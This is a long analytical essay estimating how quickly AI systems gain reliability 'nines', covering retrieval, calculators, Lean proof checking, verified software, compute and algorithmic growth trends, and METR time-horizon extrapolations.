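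Models sometimes fail to use a tool they need. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites work by Sahil Kale in which four models used web search on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that called for it. If a model skips the tool at the same rate, 6.1% to 12.5%, on the questions it would otherwise get wrong, even a flawless tool adds only 0.9 to 1.2 nines.

Once a tool is in place, further gains depend on how quickly the remaining errors fall with compute, which may be faster or slower than the errors it removed. Suppose a model fails 10% of its tasks, 9% because it has forgotten a fact and 1% because it reasons badly. Memory errors fall with a compute exponent of 0.1 and reasoning errors with an exponent of 0.3. Cutting total failures to 1% by training alone takes about 3.5 billion times the compute. A tool that supplies every missing fact cuts them to 1% immediately, and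 the next nine, from 1% to 0.1%, then takes 2,150 times the compute. If the two exponents are swapped, the tool still cuts failures to 1%, but the next nine takes 10^10 times the compute.

A tool can also make the model get wrong a task it would otherwise have got right. If this happens on one task in a thousand, the system can't exceed three nines of reliability, however many other errors the tool removes.

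### Calculators and code

Long multiplication of two 20-digit numbers takes 400 products of single digits. A model that gets each of these right 99.9% of the time, and makes no other mistakes, finds the correct answer only 67% of the time. To reach three nines on the whole problem, it would need about 5.6 nines on each product. A calculator gives the exact answer whatever the length of the numbers.

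Voting is a poor substitute for a calculator. In a test by Meyerson and colleagues, voting still left 5% of six-digit multiplications wrong, while a calculator solves such problems in a single call.

Code execution extends the same advantage to any procedure that a model can write down. For the Towers of Hanoi, a model that can run code has to get a few lines right instead of a million steps, so a longer job no longer gives it more chances to fail.

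Most of the remaining errors come from setting up the problem. Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount and someone asks for the original price. A model that adds 20% to $40 will get $48 from the calculator, but the right answer is $50. A calculator also wouldn't have prevented the rounding mistakes that Vendrow and colleagues found in bus problems, where the division was correct. A model can also copy a wrong figure into the program or misread its output.

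These faults are harder to average away than slips in arithmetic, because a program with a wrong formula gives the same wrong answer every time it runs. The developer has to sample new programs, and voting among them helps only if most of them set up the problem correctly.

The benefit of a calculator therefore depends on the mix of errors. If a model fails 10% of word problems, six percentage points from arithmetic errors and four from misunderstanding the problem, a perfect calculator raises its success rate to 96%, a gain of 0.4 of a nine. The remaining failures are misunderstandings, which a calculator can't fix.

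Majumdar describes tools as closing part of a task's resolvable gap by supplying context. This description fits a search engine better than a calculator. Under his classification, the answer to an arithmetic problem follows entirely from the question, so there is no gap to close. A calculator adds no information about the answer and helps only by doing the arithmetic more reliably than the model.

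### How retrieval scales

Retrieval gives a model text to read before it answers. In the usual design, a small network turns each passage in a collection, called a datastore, into a list of numbers that represents its content. The system does the same with the question, finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and adds those passages to the prompt.

The long-tail theory of learning suggests that retrieval could do more than add a fixed number of nines. A memorising learner needs more text and more parameters for each additional nine, while a datastore needs only more text. With a tail exponent of 1, the compute for indexing the datastore therefore grows 100-fold per nine, compared with 1,000-fold for training. With a tail exponent of 0.5, it grows 1,000-fold for indexing and 100,000-fold for training. This advantage depends on the search still finding the right passage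 as the datastore grows.

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO. The model splits text into chunks of 64 tokens, looks up similar chunks in a database, and uses them and the text that followed them to predict what comes next. Retrieval improved next-token prediction by about the same amount for models from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, and the gain was comparable to making the model ten times larger. On logarithmic axes, this shifts the curve of prediction error against model size sideways without changing its slope.

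Predictions improved as the database grew from the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia to 1.7 trillion. Some of that gain came from test passages that overlapped with the database, so the model could copy from it. On a set of mathematics exercises, retrieval didn't help.

The best evidence on how datastore size affects failures on questions comes from Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*. They gave existing models the three closest passages from a datastore of up to 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. By the usual estimates, indexing this text took less than a hundredth of the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on it, because the indexing network had only 177 million parameters and read each token once.

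Retrieval from Wikipedia alone cut the error rate of Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 35.9% to 27.4%, and retrieval from the full datastore cut it to 23.0%. The full datastore was at least 45 times the size of its Wikipedia portion, so the implied exponent for datastore size is below 0.05. At that rate, another nine would take more than 10^20 times as much text. This estimate is crude because the two collections differ in content as well as size. On Natural Questions, a set of search engine queries, Wikipedia alone did as well as the full datastore because the reference answers came from Wikipedia.

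Once the searchable text includes the right page, adding more text can't help much, and the difficulty becomes finding that page. Shao and colleagues tested this by retrieving 500 passages for each question and reordering them. A stronger network chose better passages than the original search did, but it fell well short of an "oracle" that picked passages by looking for the known answer.

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined the slope by training models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and varying the datastore size separately. A datastore with one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain they observed, and datastores up to 20 times that size added little. This is consistent with Shao and colleagues, who saw no obvious saturation, because a small, steady gain from each tenfold increase in datastore size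 looks like continuing progress on a logarithmic axis.

Smaller and less trained models gained more from retrieval in the probability they gave to the right answer, while larger and better trained ones gained more in accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Since larger models already made fewer errors, retrieval removed a larger share of their errors on those tests. Error on the tests therefore fell more steeply with model size when models used retrieval, at least up to 3 billion parameters. One likely reason is that a model needs some ability before it can use the retrieved text. Shao and colleagues similarly found that retrieval did little for the weaker Pythia models on medical and other exam questions, though it helped the better trained OLMo models.

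Retrieval also helps when the retrieved text was in the model's training data. When Singh and colleagues filled the datastore with that data, retrieval produced 72% to 92% of the gain it produced with new documents. Many of the errors that retrieval corrects are therefore failures to recall training data.

### Factual questions with web search

Recent systems gain far more from retrieval than Llama 2 did. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, reports near-perfect results when models are allowed to use tools, so it recommends using the benchmark only to measure what models remember.

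Walters and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, on 225 facts that had changed after its training ended, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. They chose these facts because the model couldn't answer correctly from memory. The table's error rates for Luna exclude questions it declined to answer.

| Model and test | Error without retrieval | Error with retrieval | Share removed | Nines gained |
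|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETRO, Natural Questions | 69.6% | 54.5% | 22% | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 73.4% | 65.4% | 11% | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 35.9% | 23.0% | 36% | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU exam questions | 54.2% | 50.7% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, changed facts, open questions | 76.7% | 6.5% | 92% | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, changed facts, checking a claim | 44.3% | 2.5% | 94% | 1.25 |

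Search added more than one nine for Luna, but Luna started from very high error rates and still ended with fewer than two nines on either test. The remaining failures were often in how it read the search results. When asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed that he was, citing PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

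Luna answered from search snippets alone in 53.6% of its searches. When Walters and colleagues gave seven model set-ups identical search results, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. Differences in the kind of question may explain part of that gap. In a more direct test on 50 claims about athletes who had changed clubs, the open model gemma-4-31b endorsed the old club 14 times when it had to search and never when the prompt included the right page. By the rule of three, no failures in 50 trials shows only that the error rate is below about 6%.

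A weaker model, qwen3-8b, still endorsed the old club in 8 of 49 cases with the page in the prompt. Walters and colleagues used the network's inner layers to estimate which answer ranked highest at each stage. In failed cases, the new club ranked ahead at first, and the old one overtook it in the final layers. So the model had registered the evidence, but its final answer came from memory. The other models were also more likely to fail the questions that Luna failed, which limits how many errors a vote among them could correct.

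Questions that need several lookups are harder. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,884 of them. In one, the model has to identify three Olympic boxers and add up their birth years. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 83.8% correctly with a search tool, making an average of 3.4 searches per question. If every search had to succeed and searches failed independently, that would mean about 95% reliability per search, close to Luna's 93.5% on single facts. No model reached 90%, the first nine, even on the questions it chose to answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came closest, at 89.7%, after declining to answer 22.2% of the full set.

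Retrieval can also return a source that is wrong. A model that reads and cites that source perfectly will still give a wrong answer, and retrieving more sources helps only if some of them are independent of the first.

### What a proof checker guarantees

In mathematics, a program can check an entire argument. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write both a theorem and its proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. Lean therefore accepts almost no faulty proofs, unless the kernel has a bug or an extra axiom has gone unnoticed.

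A formal checker's guarantee doesn't depend on sampling, so a checked proof doesn't need the thousands of trials it takes to demonstrate three nines of reliability on ordinary answers. Failure is also safer, because a system that can't find a valid proof returns nothing instead of a wrong answer.

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives, which may not mean what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. One correct way to write it is that for every natural number N there is a natural number p such that p is greater than N, and p and p + 2 are both prime. Suppose a translator writes instead that for every N there is a p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime. Choosing p = 0 makes this statement true for every N, because 0 is never greater than N and so the condition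 never applies. Lean would accept this proof, although it does not prove the conjecture.

Lean's conventions can cause similar trouble. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and the standard library defines division by zero as zero. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore be false in Lean, or true for the wrong reason.

Even a low rate of such mistakes can matter for hard problems, because a faulty statement is often easier to prove than the real one. Suppose that 5% of translations are wrong in a way that makes them trivial to prove, and that the model can prove 10% of the correctly translated problems. Of every 1,000 problems, it proves 50 faulty statements and 95 correct ones, so about a third of its checked proofs are proofs of the wrong statement.

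A developer can lower that rate by having Lean prove simple consequences that the intended statement should have, or by having two translators work separately and Lean prove their versions equivalent. Neither method detects a misreading that both translators share. Someone who understands the problem still has to read the statement, but that usually takes much less time than reading the proof.

### From competition problems to research

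Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean. It and AlphaGeometry, a companion system for geometry, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the result provides little evidence of how reliably a machine can do the translation.

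A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of six Olympiad problems in ordinary language with no tools, and former medallists graded its answers. Models can therefore find proofs without formal checking. Formal checking is valuable because it can replace the graders, who are scarce when the problems are new. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on its attempts at ten research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

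In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof. Quartz (2026) reports that the files contained no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing step. But a correct proof isn't necessarily new, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results drew on ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

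The release of October 6, 2026 was much larger and less thoroughly checked. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems and each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. The company published only the manuscripts it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so dividing the number of manuscripts by the number of problems doesn't give a success rate.

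Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 are checked and 216 are unchecked. If faulty proofs were originally spread evenly across the collection, removing them all from the checked results would add only 0.24 of a nine to the reliability of the whole collection. A reader who uses only the checked results, however, gets proofs that are almost certainly valid.

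The day after release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, Techno-Science reports. Lean catches this kind of error. The 17 manuscripts were 2.4% of the total. Some of the revisions only clarified conditions, and specialists had barely begun to read the other manuscripts, so 2.4% isn't an estimate of how many are wrong.

### Verified software

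A programmer can prove software correct in the same way, by writing down what it must do and proving that it does so for every possible input. In principle, a model that writes a program with a proof can exceed the limit that incomplete tests impose.

Writing the specification is the hard part. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, it doesn't limit how long the program can take to run.

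Most software has a far longer list of requirements, and many of them are never written down. A payment system can provably keep the total across all accounts constant while sending money to the wrong person. If a specification has 200 separate requirements and its author gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the whole specification is right only 82% of the time, even if the proof that the software meets it is flawless.

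OpenAI's audits of programming benchmarks found many tasks whose tests didn't match their descriptions, which suggests that specification mistakes are common. The benchmarks used informal descriptions and ordinary tests, so the rate for careful formal specifications could be much lower. But the tasks were small repairs to existing projects, which are easier to describe than a new system.

Software also runs on hardware, exchanges data with other programs and takes input from people. A proof about software has to include assumptions about how all of these behave, and it stops applying when one of them behaves differently. Software requirements also change when customers ask for new features, while a mathematical theorem has a fixed statement and doesn't depend on hardware, other programs or users.

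### Tasks without an exact specification

Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if the request determines the right output, as in arithmetic, formal proof and code with a complete specification. These tasks have the clearest route to many nines of reliability, because a program can do the work or check it. Once the request is exact, the main limits are how often the model finds a solution and how much compute the check needs.

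He calls factual questions, medical diagnosis and code from a vague request "ideally verifiable". A right answer exists, but the system first needs a document, a test result or a clarification. A tool can fetch the document, and a doctor can order the test, but each step has its own error rate, as Luna's reading of search results shows. No kernel can certify that the patient described the symptoms accurately.

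Creative writing and open-ended advice have no exact specification to check against. A program can still verify parts of the work, such as the length of a story, the arithmetic in a financial plan or whether a quotation appears in its source. But the quality of the whole depends on the reader, and a tool that corrects every factual error in a eulogy may not make it any more suitable for the funeral.

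Most jobs mix work that a program can check with work that it can't, and the unchecked work soon accounts for most of the errors. Suppose an assistant never fails on the 90% of its tasks that a program can check, but fails on 10% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 1%, or two nines of reliability. Better checkers can't bring it to three nines, because the checked tasks already have no failures. The failure rate on the unchecked tasks would have to fall from 10% to 1%.

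## Nines per year under fast and slowing compute growth

Training compute for the largest language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, each additional nine takes between 3 and 29 years, depending on the exponent. Better algorithms could shorten this to between 2 and 17 years, and slower compute growth would lengthen it. METR's time horizons suggest a faster pace of one nine every one to two years, but that estimate extrapolates a fitted curve to success rates where METR has too few tasks to check it.

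### How fast compute and algorithms are improving

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A summary of findings by Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The estimate has barely changed since 2024, when Epoch AI recommended a figure of four- to fivefold.

This uncertainty about the growth factor g has little effect on nines per year, because α·log10(g) depends on the logarithm of g. With an exponent α of 0.3, a nine takes 5.5 years at fourfold annual growth and 4.3 years at sixfold. Lowering the exponent to 0.2 has a larger effect, increasing the time per nine by half.

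Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. By Epoch AI's figures, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more computing power each year. Together, these multiply compute by 5.2 a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

Algorithms add to this by getting the same result from less compute. Researchers multiply physical compute by the gain in efficiency to get effective compute, so fivefold growth in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency make 15-fold growth in effective compute. The efficiency gain is much harder to measure than compute:

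- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year.
- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounts for a gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade, or 2.3-fold a year. An earlier study had estimated 22,000-fold, or 2.7-fold a year.
- Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, infer 3.5-fold a year from time horizons, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.
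- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match older ones with less compute. The gains range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year with a median of about 10, and the paper calls this method "quite unreliable".

Even the lower figures are averages over a few large jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and most of the rest to the Chinchilla correction. Developers can't repeat either change. The gains also depend on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of progress may have increased compute efficiency only 20-fold.

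Applying these figures to reliability raises another problem. An algorithm that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute counts as a threefold gain, but it may not reduce rare failures as much as tripling the compute would.

### Years per nine

The table uses a threefold gain in efficiency as its central case. It assumes that better algorithms leave the exponent unchanged and that error has no floor.

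| Yearly growth in effective compute | α = 0.05 | α = 0.15 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (compute alone) | 29 years | 9.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 15-fold (compute 5, algorithms 3) | 17 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 30-fold (compute 5, algorithms 6) | 14 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 6-fold (compute 2, algorithms 3) | 26 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 3.2-fold (compute 2, algorithms 1.6) | 39 | 13 | 6.6 | 3.9 |

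The first two exponents, 0.15 and 0.05, match the middle and end of the ImageNet curve that Zhai and colleagues measured. The exponent of 0.3 is close to the one Hestness and colleagues found for images, but theirs was for scaling data instead of compute.

If compute growth falls from fivefold to twofold while algorithms keep improving threefold a year, each nine takes about 50% longer. If algorithmic progress also slows, as in the last row, each nine takes more than twice as long.

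With an exponent of 0.3 and no algorithmic progress, one more nine takes 2,150 times the compute. Cheaper chips would offset part of that increase over the 4.8 years, but the training run would still cost about 320 times as much, turning a $500 million run into a $160 billion one. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the cost would rise only about 31-fold, to roughly $15 billion.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that training compute would grow about 3,000-fold by 2030 if the trend continued. Without better algorithms, that growth would add one nine at an exponent of 0.3 and a sixth of a nine at 0.05.

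### What could slow compute growth

The supply of AI chips already grows more slowly than training runs do. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales continue at that rate, the world's stock of AI computing power will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year as well. Training runs could then keep growing fivefold a year only by doubling their share of that stock every year or by running longer. A share that doubled every year would go from 1% to 100% in under seven years.

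Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute so far to longer runs, and describes runs of much more than a year as unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, training compute would grow about threefold a year.

Power and construction limit how quickly developers can build larger sites. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site then, the computing power of the largest site will have grown a little over twofold a year. Developers can also link several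 sites for one training run, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

These limits don't yet stop training compute from growing. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so if Colossus 2 ran at a third of its rated speed, it could do about 4×10^27 FLOP in three months. That is eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's summary.

Capital may be the tightest limit on compute growth, because spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If spending rose by a third annually, compute would still double every year. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only 49% a year, from improvements in chips. At an exponent of 0.3, an additional nine would then take 19 years from compute alone.

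Developers can also choose a smaller training run. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but it did so when reinforcement learning offered larger gains for the money, so the choice doesn't show that larger runs had become impossible. In the February 2026 thread with Tremlett, Ord cites GPT-4.5 as evidence that developers can increase training compute another tenfold after reinforcement learning has caught up with pretraining.

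Ord nevertheless predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He expects compute scaling to contribute about half as much to progress, as high-quality text runs out, reinforcement learning becomes a large share of training compute, and longer reasoning makes each request too expensive. He allows that a new way of using compute could restart growth, as reinforcement learning did. Halving compute growth on a logarithmic scale would reduce it from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, close to the slow cases in the table. Ord warns that he isn't predicting an exact speed.

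### If better algorithms also need more compute

Whether algorithms keep improving when compute slows makes more difference than the slowdown itself. Whitfill and colleagues argue that the two slow together. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute through a power law:

Y ∝ (A·C)^γ

C is training compute and A is the efficiency gained from algorithms. The logarithmic growth rate of Y is therefore γ times the sum of the growth rates of A and C.

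They then assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that compute limits how many experiments they can run. In a standard economic model of ideas, A then settles into growing at a fixed multiple r of the growth rate of experimental compute. If developers divide compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions,

growth of Y = γ·(1 + r)·(growth of compute)

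Halving the growth rate of compute halves both the growth rate of the horizon and the number of nines gained each year on a task of fixed length.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stayed nearly constant. After they corrected for models with an inefficient balance of size and data, a single slope fitted 30 measurements across about four orders of magnitude of compute. They estimated γ at 0.454. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the line levels off slightly at the top.

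The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than the old trend implies. Higher-reliability milestones are delayed more because they come later, so more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the line does bend at the top, the delays are even longer.

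Horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so the past record can't show whether one depends on the other. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months, twice as fast as the old trend. The growth rate of training compute hasn't doubled, so progress in algorithms or training methods must have sped up without a matching increase in compute, unless spending on experiments rose much faster than spending on training runs.

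### The case for faster algorithmic progress

AI systems that help with research could make up for slower compute growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, predicted that compute limits would somewhat slow the growth of horizons, and that automated research would speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the first independent evidence from inside a leading developer. Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster compute growth didn't cause this. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research,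 but considers that share very uncertain.

By a rough calculation, if capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace of capability growth means effective compute grows 225-fold a year instead of 15-fold. With compute still growing fivefold, algorithms would have to improve 45-fold a year. Every entry in the 15-fold row of the table would halve, so a nine at an exponent of 0.3 would take 1.4 years. Even if compute growth then fell to twofold, that nine would take only 1.7 years, provided algorithms kept improving 45-fold a year.

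The evidence for such a large gain is limited. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and METR says that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

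Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has sped up research but treats whether the speed-up can continue with fixed compute as a separate question. In his view, a doubling of speed without an obvious shortage of compute rules out the strongest claims that experiments limit everything, but a shortage could still arise later, when far more AI researchers compete for the same chips. He also notes that many useful algorithms may work only at larger scales, in which case developers with fixed compute would never find them.

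An alternative version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues gives research labour a weight of about two thirds in the search for algorithms and compute one third, and it assumes that staff grow 1.6-fold a year. With those figures, if compute growth fell to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about tenfold every year to keep horizons growing at the same pace. AI could plausibly supply one tenfold increase, but keeping horizons on trend for five years would take a 100,000-fold increase.

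### Reading nines from time horizons

We can estimate nines per year from time horizons without an exponent for compute. Under Ord's constant-failure-rate model, each further nine requires a horizon ten times as long, which takes 13 months if horizons double every four months and 23 months if they double every seven.

METR instead fits a logistic curve, on which the odds of success are

(h/t)^b

where h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On short tasks the error rate is then proportional to t^b, and each nine requires a horizon 10^(1/b) times as long. METR's note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. In the same measurement, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The odds are 4 to 1 at 80% success, so

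b = ln(4)/ln(289/27) = 0.58

Each nine therefore takes a horizon about 51 times as long. That is 5.7 doublings, or 23 months at four months each.

Hamilton (2026) used a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate can fall during a task. Its shape parameter is about 0.6 for AI agents, so the error rate on short tasks is proportional to t^0.6. The table shows all three curves applied to the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5.

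| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Time per further nine, at four-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 4 minutes | 13 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 44 minutes | 13 minutes | 15 seconds | 22 months |
| Logistic through both estimates | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 seconds | 23 months |

The 99% horizons are extrapolations that range from seconds to minutes. When Hamilton fitted the Weibull and logistic curves to the same data, the Weibull curve gave the shorter 99% horizon, so even which curve gives the shorter horizon depends on the data. The extrapolations also depend on the curves keeping the same shape as horizons grow.

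The horizons of a single model don't determine that shape precisely. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the 80% horizon stays at 27 minutes, each nine requires a horizon 10 times as long at the low end of the interval and 560 times as long at the high end. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because errors in the two horizons tend to go in the same direction.

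The same type of curve gives a different result for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its horizons of 59 and 15 minutes make b almost exactly 1, so each additional nine takes a tenfold longer horizon, as it would under a constant failure rate.

Two comparisons give conflicting evidence on whether high reliability advances much more slowly than the 50% horizon. In the nine months between the two models' releases, the 50% horizon grew 4.9-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.8-fold. But Naam gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, 16 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or four doublings in little more than a year. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, so neither comparison gives a firm rate.

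Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR estimates in its note that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, every measured 99% horizon would be zero. The existing suite has only about 230 tasks, according to a March analysis by METR (2026), and they range in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

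METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that time horizons at higher reliability will follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR fits each model's whole curve with two parameters, so results on tasks that a model nearly always fails can change its estimated 80% horizon.

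"80% reliability" also has more than one meaning. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates success on a task of average difficulty for its length from success on a task picked at random. Both definitions give the same time horizon at 50%, but at 80% unusually hard tasks lower the random-task horizon, and the two horizons can differ by a factor of ten. A developer who can't choose which requests arrive needs the random-task figure.

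In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. To reach a 99% success rate on tasks of this length, a later model has to succeed consistently on nearly all the tasks that GPT-5 always failed, not just those with mixed results.

### Why the two estimates disagree

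To put both estimates on the same scale, we can calculate the exponent that would produce the pace implied by time horizons. The table is based on an assumed 15-fold annual growth in effective compute and the logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Doubling time of horizons | Curve | Time per nine | Exponent required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Constant failure rate | 23 months | 0.44 |
| 7 months | Logistic | 40 months | 0.26 |
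| 4 months | Constant failure rate | 13 months | 0.77 |
| 4 months | Logistic | 23 months | 0.45 |

All four exponents are well above the 0.05 to 0.15 from the ImageNet curve. Part of the difference is probably real, because METR uses self-contained software tasks with clear success criteria, while ImageNet includes ambiguous photographs and wrong labels that keep the error rate up. Within the Llama and Qwen families, the horizon grew as the 0.454 power of compute with no change in algorithms. Multiplying 0.454 by b gives an error exponent of 0.27 on the logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.5, or 0.45 under a constant failure rate. Software tasks may therefore gain nines from compute two or three times as fast as image classification.

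Since 2024, horizons have also grown because of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools, which the exponent for training compute leaves out. Studies of algorithmic efficiency that use pretraining loss don't capture most of these gains. With γ at 0.454, horizons would double every four months only if effective compute grew about 100-fold a year, which means a 20-fold improvement in algorithms on top of fivefold growth in compute. Some of the recent gains come from one-off changes, such as introducing reinforcement learning, so four-month doublings may not last.

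The horizon estimate also assumes that error has no floor. All three curves approach perfect reliability on short enough tasks, so a longer horizon always adds nines, which isn't true of work that includes vague requests.

### Progress on tasks of fixed length

*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November report on how well its coding agents complete real research work, provides the closest thing to a direct observation. It groups tasks by how long they would take a person.

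| Human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Nines gained | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 0.15 | 2.9 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 0.13 | 3.6 |

The agents would need about four years to gain each nine on the shorter tasks and four and a half on the longer ones. But nines understate progress when most attempts fail, since going from 1% to 50% success adds only 0.3 of a nine. The odds of success are a better measure of the pace, because a tenfold rise in the odds adds one nine once failures are rare. At the observed rate, the odds rise tenfold in about 15 months for the shorter tasks and 13 months for the longer ones.

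These figures are close to the 13 months from the constant-failure-rate model, but they come from a period when the agents still failed more than half of the tasks. If the odds of success kept rising at the same pace, agents would reach 90% success on the shorter tasks in early 2028 and 99% about 16 months later. The tasks also change, because researchers give agents different work as the agents improve. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models.

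Reliability inside companies is much lower than METR's horizons suggest. Naam estimates 80% horizons for real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate allows for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that METR's trend, extrapolated, would give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts.

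METR has begun to test work that is harder to grade. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include designing evaluations for METR's own researchers to use. The researchers judged none of the models' designs useful, so the error rate was 100% and there are no nines to count yet.

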